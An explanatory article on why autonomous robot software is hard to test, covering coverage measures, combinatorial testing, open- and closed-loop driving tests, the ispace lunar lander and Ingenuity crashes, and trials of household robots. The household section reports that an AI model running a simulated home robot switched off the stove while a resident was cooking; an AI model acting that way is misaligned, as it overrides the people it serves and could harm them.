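# Why autonomous robot software is hard to test: the variety of situations it meets and the way they react to it

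## What a test of an autonomous robot has to cover

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person steering it moment by moment. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, planetary landers and the machines that carry plates in some restaurants. Before release, their makers test the software much as other software makers do, by running it on chosen cases and comparing what happens with what should happen. Software makers can't run every case, and this is a much bigger problem for robots, because a robot meets ground, objects, people and other machines that its makers did not choose, and many of these respond to what the robot does.

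### The loop, and the parts of a test

An autonomous robot works in a loop. Its software uses readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then picks an action and sends commands to the motors. The action moves the robot and may also make a pedestrian step back or a driver brake, so the next readings depend partly on what the robot just did.

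*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) treats the robot and its surroundings as two players in a game. A driverless car controls its speed and steering but not the other vehicles, the pedestrians or the weather, so its plans have to anticipate what these will do next, much as a chess player anticipates an opponent's moves. If anything, the car's problem is harder, because a chess player knows every legal move the opponent could make, and nobody has a list of everything that could happen on a street.

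A software test has four parts. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, illustrates them with a restaurant robot. The precondition, or starting state, is that the robot is on, has a map of the restaurant and has located itself in the kitchen. The input is a command to go to Table 3. The expected outcome is that the robot finds a clear path, avoids anything that moves into its way and never exceeds 0.8 metres per second. The postcondition, or end state, is that the robot has stopped within 0.3 metres of the table and signalled that the job is done.

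The expected outcome is usually the hardest of these to write down. A program that adds up invoices has one right total, but a robot that meets a waiter in a narrow aisle could wait, back up or edge past, and all of these might be fine. Software testers call the difficulty of knowing the right result the oracle problem, and Chur and colleagues judge it particularly severe in robotics. Testers can partly avoid it by checking a rule that must hold at every moment, whatever path the robot takes. Sifakis distinguishes goals that must hold throughout, such as never colliding, from goals that the robot completes, such as parking. A test needs some of each, because a robot that never leaves the kitchen could have a perfect safety record without doing its job.

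### What the usual lists leave out

Testers cannot run every possible test, so they need a way to tell when they have done enough. They usually measure coverage, the share of items on some list that the tests have exercised at least once. The list might hold the lines of the program or the entries in the specification, and the choice of list determines what the coverage figure shows.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, argue that the usual lists of what to test are wrong for robots. They write that autonomous robot software is hard to test because it must deal with a wide and diverse range of external situations, including terrain, obstacles, humans and peer robots. Other vehicles also respond to the robot, which changes what it senses and therefore what it does next. Many of the things around the robot that matter are unrelated to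 its task. The robot may also have to obey rules written for people, such as the UK Highway Code, which are both detailed and ambiguous.

One example is a driverless car that has to overtake an over-wide vehicle, such as a lorry carrying a small house. The car's software might have rules for overtaking but no logic for a vehicle that sticks out of its lane.

Code coverage will not reveal this. The testers can have the car overtake ordinary cars until every line of the overtaking code has run, and report full coverage. The fault is a line that nobody wrote, and a list of the lines in the program cannot include it. (Few robotics researchers seem to lean on code coverage anyway. Chur and colleagues found two papers on testing based on the program's internal structure, and none on running every statement or every branch, though a count of publications says little about what companies do in-house.)

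Requirements coverage, in which testers check the robot against each entry in its specification, fails for a different reason. If the specification has no entry for over-wide vehicles, the car can satisfy every entry and still hit the lorry. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the software meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification is right for the world in which the robot will work. The car passes verification, but its makers left over-wide vehicles out of the specification, and tests derived from that specification are unlikely to reveal the omission.

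Scenario coverage comes closer. A scenario is a fixed sequence of events that a test plays through. A thoughtful team might well write one in which a car overtakes a wide lorry that holds a steady speed on a straight road. The car may pass that test but fail when the lorry drifts towards the centre line halfway through, or when the car has to abandon the manoeuvre but the gap behind the lorry has closed. Hawkins and Alexander expect teams to write fairly few scenarios and explore each one narrowly, whereas much of the interesting behaviour starts once the robot has left the planned course.

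Testers may share the programmers' assumptions, and their tests then miss the errors that those assumptions cause. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes a hypothetical courier robot whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather but has no sensible plan for snow. A tester who works through the conditions that the software distinguishes will get satisfactory results in all three and never think of snow.

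### Situations, and the bet behind every box

One approach is to draw the list of things to test from the world the robot operates in. A situation here is a starting state of the robot and its surroundings, together with the rules by which that state can develop. Unlike a scenario, it does not specify a particular sequence of events. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of possible situations that the tests have included.

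A test can cover only a defined set of situations, because the set of all situations is for practical purposes infinite. Alexander and colleagues show how a team might reduce it for a simulated car. If roads meet only at right angles, a junction can have a road to the north, east, south or west in any combination except none, which makes 15 shapes. If the car must deal with each of four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, heavy lorry and pedestrian) at each shape of junction, the team has 15 × 4 = 60 combinations to cover. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) uses only 16 situations, defined by four yes/no factors (a door to pass, an obstacle in the path, a human present, another robot present). It also estimates how likely one situation is to lead to another. For example, when none of the four factors is present, the chance that a human appears next is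 0.03 and the chance that another robot appears is 0.05.

Ticking a box after one test relies on what Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the software behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all the situations that a test plan puts in the same class. Every test plan relies on some such assumption, even if it is unstated. The assumption can fail for their own 60 boxes. Suppose the car's software ignores the length of other vehicles. At a T-junction it may try to turn at the same moment as a heavy lorry, without allowing for the extra time the lorry needs to clear the junction or for the swing of its back wheels. The fault shows only if the two approach from particular roads with particular timing, and the box "lorry, T-junction" specifies neither, so a team could tick all 60 boxes and miss it.

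So the categories of situation to be tested need a basis, such as a record of what has caused trouble for similar robots, as Alexander and colleagues say. They also warn against relying on any single kind of coverage, and against letting a computer generate tests just to cover every category, since those tests may be technically adequate but very easy. They claim only that situation coverage makes people list the situations a robot could meet, and that someone who does this is less likely to repeat the programmers' oversights. The claim is plausible, but the early evidence for it was thin. When Hawkins and Alexander planted faults in a small simulated car, tests guided by situation coverage did only very slightly better than random ones.

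### Two sums

The number of situations to test grows quickly with the number of factors used to describe them. Suppose a team describes a car's surroundings by ten factors, such as the light, the weather, the road surface, the lane width and the type of vehicle ahead, and allows each factor five values. Even this crude description gives 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one minute per run, a simulator running continuously would need about 18.6 years to test them all. A hundred simulators would need about 68 days, which a large company could manage, but each additional factor would multiply that time by five.

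That calculation covers only the starting conditions. Even from a single start, events can unfold in many ways if there is one other agent, meaning a person, vehicle or robot that acts for itself. A driver who can brake, hold speed or accelerate at each of ten successive moments has 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible courses, which would take 41 days to test in one-minute runs. Across all 9,765,625 starts, the same driver gives about 577 billion courses, or 1.1 million years of runs.

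No team would or should run all of these tests, because most involve unrealistic behavior, such as a driver alternately stamping on the brake and the accelerator. But to rule out the unrealistic ones, the team needs to know how real drivers respond to this particular car, which is a large part of what it hoped to learn from testing. The answer can also change with each new version of the software, because drivers respond differently to a car that moves differently.

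A well-known shortcut avoids most of the 9,765,625 runs. If a failure needs only two factors to take particular values, it is enough for every pair of values from different factors to appear together in some run. Ten factors make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. A single run covers 45 of them, so at least 25 runs are needed. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists 36 as the smallest number for which a construction was known. Its figures are 185 runs to cover every triple of values and 1,245 to cover every four, which still takes less than a day at one minute per run.

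Testing only pairs cuts the time from eighteen years to 36 minutes, but how many failures it catches depends on how many factors combine to cause them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most software failures, three or more caused progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involved no more than six. NIST therefore considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. For ten factors with five values each, Colbourn and colleagues list a set of 44,368 tests that covers every combination of six, which would take one simulator about a month.

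Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss an ordinary situation. NIST gives an example in which five runs cover every pair of values for four on/off factors. For the ground vehicle, the factors could be whether a door, an obstacle, a human and another robot are present. One run could have none of the four, and each of the other four runs could leave out exactly one. These runs cover every pair, but the vehicle never meets a human on an open floor with no door, obstacle or other robot around, which is probably the most ordinary encounter it will have.

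The shortcut also covers only the factors on the list. If vehicle width is not among the ten, the method does not ensure that any test includes the over-wide lorry. It again relies on the uniformity hypothesis, because the five values of each factor have to represent all the values between them.

A tester cannot set the reacting driver's actions at the ten moments independently, because whether "accelerate" at the seventh moment is dangerous, or even possible, depends on everything both cars did in the previous six. The same method would treat the moments as ten factors with three values each, and on paper 14 runs would cover every pair. But covering pairs gives no assurance of hitting a sequence of five or six steps, and faults that need a specific sequence of events are notoriously hard to find by random testing, as Hawkins and Alexander note.

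### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Tests also differ in whether the robot's actions have any effect. In an open-loop test, the tester feeds recorded inputs to the software, and the software's outputs don't affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what it senses next.

Open-loop tests are popular with developers of driving software because they need no simulator, run fast and give the same score every time on the same recording. However, they miss the consequences of the software's own errors. Suppose the software steers twenty centimetres to the left of where the human driver went. The next recorded image comes from where the human was, so the error disappears. On a road, the car would still be twenty centimetres off and would make its next decision from there. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop tests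 cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), points out that they often penalise a good manoeuvre because the human chose a different one, which is a form of the oracle problem.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for seven driving systems. The open-loop score was the average distance between the system's planned path and a recorded reference path. The closed-loop score came from driving in a simulator with traffic that reacted to the system. The system with the smallest open-loop error came second to last in the simulator. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only seven systems, a correlation this weak can't be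 distinguished from chance.

Newer open-loop scores, which check the planned path for collisions, lane departures and progress, match closed-loop results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. They still misrank some systems. One came third in the open-loop ranking, with the best safety scores of all eight, but fifth in the simulator, largely because it drove so cautiously that it was penalized for slowness. The difference is partly due to how the two benchmarks award points, and eight systems is a small sample. Wang and colleagues' comparison is a reason to distrust the older open-loop scores and to treat the newer ones as a rough filter.

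Some tests close the loop only for the robot being tested. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car drives itself through a simulated scene and senses the results of its own actions, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does.

A lander needs a closed-loop test even though the ground never reacts to it, because steering differently takes it over different terrain. Surroundings that react also add the branching in the second sum. The cases below run roughly from surroundings that do not react to the robot, beginning with the surface of the Moon, to people and other robots that do.

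## Terrain: a Moon lander and a Mars helicopter over ground they were not tested for

Even without traffic or pedestrians to avoid, a lander crashed on the Moon in 2023 and a helicopter crashed on Mars in 2024. The lander crashed because its estimate of its height was wrong, and the helicopter because its estimate of its sideways speed was wrong.

The lander and the helicopter both relied on an estimator, a program that combines readings from several imperfect sensors into one estimate of height, speed and direction. The estimator predicts where the machine is now from where it was a moment ago and from the readings of an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these predictions add up, so the estimator keeps correcting them with readings from a sensor pointed at the ground. To turn those readings into a height or a speed, it has to assume something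 about the ground.

### A true reading, thrown away

The Tokyo company ispace launched its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, in December 2022. It crashed on 26 April 2023, Japan time, and a month later ispace (2023) published its engineers' findings from the flight data. The descent began at 00:40 from an altitude of about 100 kilometres, and touchdown was due at about 1:43. At first the descent went to plan. SpaceNews reported that the height calculated from the inertial unit had come to match the height above the ground measured by the laser rangefinder.

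Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater on the way to its landing site inside. The ground below dropped by about three kilometres, so the rangefinder correctly showed a sharp rise in height above the ground, although the lander had not climbed.

The software compared each rangefinder reading with its own estimate of the height, and used the reading only if the two differed by less than a set limit. ispace had included this filter so that a faulty rangefinder could not disrupt the landing. A sudden jump of three kilometres looked the same as a fault, so the software discarded that reading and the ones after it.

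A made-up example shows why the lander never recovered. Suppose the software discards any altitude reading more than one kilometre from its estimate. The estimate is six kilometres when the reading jumps from six to nine, so the software discards the reading and updates the estimate from the inertial unit alone. A little later the estimate is five and the reading eight, so the software discards that reading too. This can continue all the way down, because the software checks the sensor against an estimate that only the sensor could correct.

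The estimate reached zero when the lander was still about five kilometres up. The cliff accounts for three of those kilometres. ispace did not explain the other two, but drift in the uncorrected estimate is a likely cause. The lander was upright and moving at less than one metre per second, as it should have been at touchdown, and it kept descending at that speed. At one metre per second, five kilometres takes 83 minutes. The propellant ran out long before that, and the lander fell. An object dropped from five kilometres above the Moon lands about 79 seconds later at roughly 127 metres per second, which fits the more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported.

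### The change of landing site

The rim of Atlas Crater was already on the maps. ispace originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. It changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, a review at which engineers normally settle the detailed design. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the company did this to get the most out of the mission for itself and the customers whose equipment it was carrying.

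According to Moon Monday, a newsletter by the space writer Jatan Mehta, Ujiie also said that the simulations did use real terrain data. He said ispace had tested extensively for the plain, but chose the crater only about a month before launch. ispace says that it ran numerous simulated landings, but that these did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The lander had to cross the crater's rim to reach the new landing spot, so checking the spot alone would have missed the danger.

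Another company, Draper, had developed the software, but ispace took the blame and traced the failure to the requirements it had given Draper. The filter met those requirements, but they suited flat ground, so the crash was a failure of validation more than of verification.

### Ground with too little to track

Ingenuity was a helicopter weighing less than two kilograms that travelled to Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed it for up to five test flights over 30 days, but it made 72 flights in almost three years and flew more than 30 times farther than planned, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 17 kilometres and just under 130 minutes in the air. JPL slides from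 2021 give design values of 5 metres for height and 300 metres for range, but individual flights eventually reached 24 metres and 704 metres.

The helicopter estimated its speed with a camera that pointed straight down and took 30 pictures a second. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*, the software found distinctive features in each picture and measured how far they had moved since the previous one. On one early flight, the loss of a single image made the helicopter fly erratically until it landed, a fault unrelated to the terrain.

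The software can calculate speed from a feature's shift between pictures only if it has the distance to the feature. *A Map-based Localization System for Ingenuity using Deep Image Matching* (Georgakis, Pisanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that one pixel covers about 4.2 centimetres of ground from a height of 12 metres and 2.8 centimetres from 8 metres. A helicopter flying at one metre per second moves 3.3 centimetres between pictures, so a pebble 12 metres below shifts by about 0.8 pixels and one 8 metres below by about 1.2. Ingenuity measured its height above the ground with a laser altimeter, and its engineers simplified the rest by having the software treat all features as lying on flat ground.

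If the ground on the helicopter's left is four metres higher than the ground on its right, features on the left cross the picture 1.5 times as fast as those on the right. Software that treats all the features as equally distant then calculates that the helicopter is turning. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, explained in NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* that uneven ground causes errors in the estimated heading, which make the helicopter fly in a slightly wrong direction.

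JPL had accepted this limit before the first flight to reduce risk and cost. While Ingenuity was still on its way to Mars, Brockers, Delaune and colleagues wrote in *Advanced Navigation for Future Mars Rotorcraft* that it could fly only over "benign, flat and level terrain". Flight 9, in July 2021, dipped into an eroded crater, so the team simulated the flight beforehand, slowed the helicopter at the crucial point and set aside a landing area 50 metres in radius, much larger than before. Ingenuity landed 47 metres from the centre. In November 2022 the team installed software that used elevation maps to correct the flat-ground assumption, as NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes.

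The update dealt with the shape of the ground, but the software still needed enough visible detail to track. JPL had designed the system for pebbly ground, and by late 2023 Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater full of steep, smooth sand ripples. Flight 70, in December, crossed the widest stretch of sandy, nearly featureless terrain it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The team later told SpaceNews that the navigation system was starting to have trouble on that flight, though no more than on some earlier ones. On flight 71 the trouble caused an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, and seemed undamaged.

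Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was planned as a short vertical hop to help the team work out the helicopter's location. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features, and by 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

Without ground features to track, an estimator of this kind relies on its inertial sensors, which measure gravity along with the helicopter's own acceleration. If the estimated tilt is wrong by one degree, the estimator counts a small part of Martian gravity, about 0.065 metres per second squared, as sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is off by almost 0.8 metres per second, and Ingenuity could land safely only at speeds up to about 0.5. The one-degree error is an illustration, since JPL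 has no direct measurement of what went wrong in the estimate.

In JPL's most likely scenario, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple hard while moving sideways, which made it pitch and roll suddenly. This bent the fast-spinning rotor blades beyond their limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the surge in power demand cut communications. Grip said that several scenarios fit the data, and that fatigue or unseen damage from flight 71 could have broken the blades just before touchdown. He was more confident that the root cause was poor navigation over visually bland terrain, possibly made worse by the slopes.

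### Whether more terrain tests would have found the faults

The estimator in each machine relied on an assumption about the ground that held only over some terrain. The lander's software in effect assumed that the measured height would never change much faster than the lander itself was moving, which is a good rule over a plain. Ingenuity's assumed that there would always be features to track. Successful tests and flights over suitable ground add no evidence about unsuitable ground. Treating Ingenuity's seventy-odd flights as one class and expecting the next to go like the others would be a form of the uniformity hypothesis.

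One more simulation would very probably have exposed the lander's problem. ispace already had the terrain data and a simulator that used it, and a run along the new route would have ended with the simulated lander hovering five kilometres above the crater floor. The Moon is also easy to test for in one respect, because the rim of Atlas Crater stays where it is, unlike the water on a flooded road that a robotaxi might meet. The problem was missed because ispace changed the route late, for commercial reasons, and didn't update its test plan to match.

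Still, not every test that included a three-kilometre jump would have exposed the problem. A tester could have tried the jump on the filter alone, watched the filter reject it, and recorded a pass, because the filter was designed to reject such jumps. This is the oracle problem again, since a failed rangefinder and a real cliff can produce the same reading. Only a test that also simulates the ground and the lander's true height can show that the rejection was a mistake.

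ispace could not have fixed the fault simply by deleting the filter, because that would have left the lander unprotected if the rangefinder really did break. A common safeguard is to trust a sensor again after it has disagreed with the estimate for long enough, but a sensor that has failed for good also disagrees for a long time. The software needs independent information, such as readings from a second kind of sensor or a stored map of the heights along the route, to tell a working sensor from a failed one. A test plan has to include both the cliff and the failed sensor, because a change that handles one can easily make the software mishandle the other.

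Ingenuity is a weaker example of a gap in testing. More tests over sand might have shown the team how many features the system needed, but the team already knew that it needed texture. The team also had no good way to check the ground ahead, because the orbital maps of Jezero Crater have pixels 25 centimetres wide, six to nine times coarser than Ingenuity's own pictures. The maps could show a field of ripples but not any pebbles on it. By flight 72 the helicopter was sitting among the ripples, and the alternative to flying was to leave it there. JPL might have avoided the sand earlier, but the helicopter was built for five flights and had made 69 by then, so risking it on difficult ground was reasonable.

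### What changed afterwards

ispace tried again in June 2025 with a lander called RESILIENCE. Ujiie said beforehand that the company had modified the software and carefully chosen the approach to the landing site, as Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reported. RESILIENCE crashed as well. Its rangefinder began to give valid readings too late, only about a kilometre above the surface according to Moon Monday, and the lander could not slow down in time. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* gives its last reported state as 193 metres up and moving at 42 metres per second.

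ispace found a different cause for the second crash, although it looked like the first. In an analysis published later that month, ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software, the propulsion system and a wrongly mounted sensor, and concluded that the rangefinder had probably either deteriorated in flight or been weaker than expected from the start. Company officials said that the software fixes from the first mission had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The rangefinder was a new model because the supplier had stopped making the old one. So the 2023 filter guarded against a real danger, a faulty rangefinder.

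Terrain may still have played a part, since Payload lists a poorly reflecting surface among the possible reasons for the late readings, along with wear in flight and the lander's speed. ispace had tested its landing sensors at several Moon-like places on Earth. India checked the rangefinder on its Chandrayaan 3 lander in lunar orbit before the descent, and Mehta guesses that ispace did not do the same.

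ispace's response was to choose its landing sensors afresh and expand its testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen (about 10 million dollars) over its next two missions. An external task force also gave it seven recommendations, and ispace answered with company-wide work on reducing risk. The next attempt is some way off. In November 2026 the company finished the preliminary design review of its new lander, ULTRA, which it plans to launch in 2028, according to the Japanese space news site sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026).

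Engineers are working on navigation for future Mars helicopters, larger than Ingenuity, that might fly ten kilometres at a time. Ingenuity's position estimate drifted by 2 to 12 per cent of the distance flown, which over ten kilometres would be 200 to 1,200 metres. Georgakis and colleagues correct the drift by using a neural network to match the helicopter's pictures to orbital maps. On Ingenuity's images, 89.4 per cent of the estimated positions were correct to within five metres and 99.8 per cent to within ten. This would help a helicopter find its way, but it would not have saved flight 72, which needed an accurate speed estimate in its last few seconds. The worst matches also tended to be over ground with little texture or with repeating patterns.

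Engineers can also test over more kinds of ground in simulation. *MARTIAN* (2026) is a tool that renders aerial views of Mars from orbital data, so that developers can train and test navigation software on them. Its source images are too coarse to show the pebbles that Ingenuity tracked, so detail that fine has to come from elsewhere.

Drones on Earth have the same difficulty when they fly without satellite positioning. *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), a paper on drones that inspect places with few visual landmarks, concludes that a position estimate from inertial sensors alone cannot be guaranteed to stay reliable for long. In its solution, the drone drops markers on the ground or marks walls within reach, then tracks those marks.

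## Objects and rooms: household robots in homes they have not seen

Like the rim of a crater, a cup on a kitchen counter does not react to a robot. But a household robot has to pick the cup up, and the cup, the counter and the light are different in every home. *π0.5* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its household robots, gives this variety as the reason most commercial robots stay in factories and warehouses, where the objects and their places are known beforehand.

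Household robots increasingly learn their behaviour from data. A neural network, which roboticists call a policy, takes in camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and produces motor commands. Its makers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots through similar jobs. Code coverage is useless for testing a policy, because the same lines of code run on every picture, whether or not the training data included anything like it. Testers also can't check each condition the software distinguishes, because nobody wrote those conditions down. So they put the robot in a room, give it the instruction and count how often it succeeds.

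In a new kitchen, nearly everything in the robot's camera images is different. The worktop may be shiny stone instead of wood, the drawers may have knobs instead of bars, the plates may be black, and the window may be behind the robot instead of in front of it. If the robot drops a plate, the tester can't tell which difference caused it. In a laboratory, testers can change one thing at a time. *WLA³* (2026) describes such tests on a physical robot, with separate settings for new object positions, new lighting and new backgrounds, and reports an average success rate of 81.9 per cent over six tasks. A robot that copes with each change alone may still fail when several occur together, such as a dark plate on a dark worktop in the evening.

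### Two tests in unfamiliar rooms

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, plus far more material from other robots and the web. They then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home, about 90 in total, and many lasted two to five minutes.

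Black and colleagues write that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes. Their score is the share of steps completed, which is more generous than a success rate. Four dishes are worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50 per cent. The robots kept having trouble with some things, including unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open.

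To measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places, the team tested the policy in mock kitchens and bedrooms. They trained versions of it on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, and gave each version the same number of distinct examples so that only the variety of places differed. Scores generally rose with the number of places, and the 104-place version did about as well as a control version trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves. For these few chores, training on about a hundred places seems to have closed most of the gap. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulation, where success in ten new kitchens rose as the number of training kitchens went from 5 to 25 to 2,500.

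New objects caused less trouble than one might expect. Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 83 per cent for kinds of object that were in the training data and 94 per cent for kinds that were not, such as a funnel and a pair of safety goggles. The tasks differed, and the robot only had to put the new objects into a drawer, so the higher rate doesn't mean that new objects are easier.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports success rates for physical robots that stored shoes, packed a bag, organised a table and tidied a sofa. The policy had been trained on all four tasks, but not in those rooms or with those objects. A version trained only on robot recordings succeeded 26 per cent of the time. A version trained first on 20,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers, and then on the robot recordings, succeeded 75 per cent of the time, and a model twice the size reached 79 per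 cent.

In *LocoManiLab* (2026), which covers humanoid robots, even the policy that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded at them only 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent on tasks from its training.

Both tests in unfamiliar rooms come from the companies that built the policies. Results from simulated homes are less favourable. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose the actions of a robot that worked alongside smart-home devices. The testers tried it in one main house and then in ten others, keeping only the 174 pairings of home and task that a scripted program could complete. Based on its results in the main house, Gemma was expected to pass 105 of them (60.3 per cent), but it passed 73 (42.0 per cent). It also did things in the new homes that it had never done in the main run, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it did in seven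 of the eight homes that included that task.

### How many trials a success rate needs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials. Its estimated success rate is 80 per cent, but another 50 trials would probably give a different count. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 67 to 89 per cent, so the robot may fail between one time in nine and one time in three.

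Comparing two policies takes many more trials. The usual formula for the number of trials of each is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For 80 and 85 per cent this comes to 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 trials of each policy. At two to five minutes a trial, the 1,800 trials would take 60 to 150 hours, not counting the time to put the dishes back.

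Large improvements are much easier to confirm than small ones. Fewer than 20 trials of each version would usually be enough to distinguish Xiaomi's success rates of 26 and 75 per cent, but distinguishing 75 from 79 per cent would take about 1,700 of each. Black and colleagues normally ran 40 trials per version in the mock rooms, so they could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points when they found that the 104-place version matched the control.

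Few teams run hundreds of trials per policy. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports more than 800 physical trials of 90 seconds each, which took over 20 hours of robot time, but these were split among seven policies, and the team could run each variant of each task only once per policy. Small differences between policies are easy to overinterpret. *SceneSmith* (2026) reports that one policy succeeded in 16 of 100 simulated rooms and a deliberately weakened version in 12 of the same rooms, and takes this as confirmation that the two differ. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if the stronger policy succeeded in every room where the weaker one did, plus four more. Even then, if the two policies were equally good, all four of those rooms would favour the same policy one time in eight by chance, so the evidence is weak.

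The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but ten trials in one kitchen are not, because they share the same drawer handles and light. *RDT2* (2026) reports physical tests with 256 trials per task and more than 100 new objects, enough to estimate an 80 per cent success rate to within about five percentage points. But the tests took place in only three environments, and more trials there could not show how the robot would do in a fourth. A robot that worked in only six homes out of ten would still work in all three of a random selection about one time in five.

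### One home rebuilt in fifty layouts

Simulation makes it easier to run many trials, if the simulated home is like a real one. For *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) photographed and measured a room in a real home. An AI coding agent found matching 3D models of the furniture and objects online, or built them from the photographs, and people checked the results against the real room. The team assembled a copy of the room in a simulator and made 50 layouts from it by changing the floor plan and moving the furniture. They also varied colours, lighting, clutter and the starting positions of the robot and the objects. All of these vary together in the tests, as they would in a new home.

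The simulated robot is a copy of the AgiBot G1, a wheeled machine with two arms. Its tasks range from hanging a cap on a coat rack to open-ended requests such as preparing for guests, with 30 trials of each. Most scores measure how far the robot got through a task, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best of eleven learned policies averaged 18.0 over five abilities, and none scored above 2.0 on the open-ended requests. The best system averaged 48.5 over the five abilities and scored 15.4 on the open-ended requests. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to plan the work, write control code and call a learned policy for some movements. The π0.5 policy had done well in Physical Intelligence's three homes, but it averaged only 11.9 in this simulation, which used a different robot and different chores.

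Mao and colleagues also ran three systems on matched tasks in the real home, again with 30 trials of each. The average scores were somewhat lower than in simulation. The score for GPT-6 Astra working through control code alone fell from 34.2 to 31.9, and those for the two learned policies fell from 17.8 to 13.5 and from 8.5 to 8.2. The ranking stayed the same, so the simulator seems good enough for choosing between systems, at least when their scores are this far apart. Scores for handling disturbances from people or changes in lighting fell further, from 42.7 in simulation to 30.0 in reality for the better of the two learned policies.

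However, the real home was the one the team had copied, and they had recorded training demonstrations there. The comparison shows how well the simulator represents that home, but not how the robot would do in another home. The 50 layouts are also variations on a single home, and they would include an odd drawer handle, like those π0.5 had difficulty with, only if somebody added one.

### Test campaigns assembled from parts

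Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOVAST*, describe a tool that produces variety more systematically by building each test in steps. One component draws a floor plan, the next picks a start and a goal that the robot can reach on that plan, and another places obstacles along the route. Others set the sensor noise and the navigation software's settings. Each component combines its own options with every partial test from the earlier ones, so the number of tests multiplies. In one campaign, the robot drove its route once or twice, with four levels of sensor noise and four rates of lost sensor messages. These 32 combinations on each of 56 routes gave 1,792 configurations.

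The team tried this on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in five indoor maps, one based on a real university building. They ran each of 5,480 configurations 20 times, which took about seven hours on a large computing cluster and covered 1,873 simulated kilometres.

| Campaign | Configurations | What counted as failure | Successful runs | Share of failures from configurations that failed every time |
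|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,872 | Coming too close to an obstacle | 61% | 94% |
| Robustness | 1,792 | Losing track of its own position | 83% | 33% |
| Performance | 1,816 | Straying too far from the ideal path | 98% | 35% |

Twenty runs of a configuration estimate its success rate only to within about 22 percentage points either way. That is far too coarse to tell 80 per cent from 85, but enough to separate configurations that nearly always fail from those that nearly always succeed. In the safety campaign, almost all the failures came from configurations that nearly always failed, mostly ones with many obstacles or with an obstacle that appeared in the robot's path, so a tester there would learn more from new configurations than from further repeats. In the robustness campaign, two thirds of the failures came from configurations that sometimes succeeded, and running each configuration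 once would have missed many of these failures. Failures clustered at corners, doorways and walls, and not simply because the robot passed those places most often.

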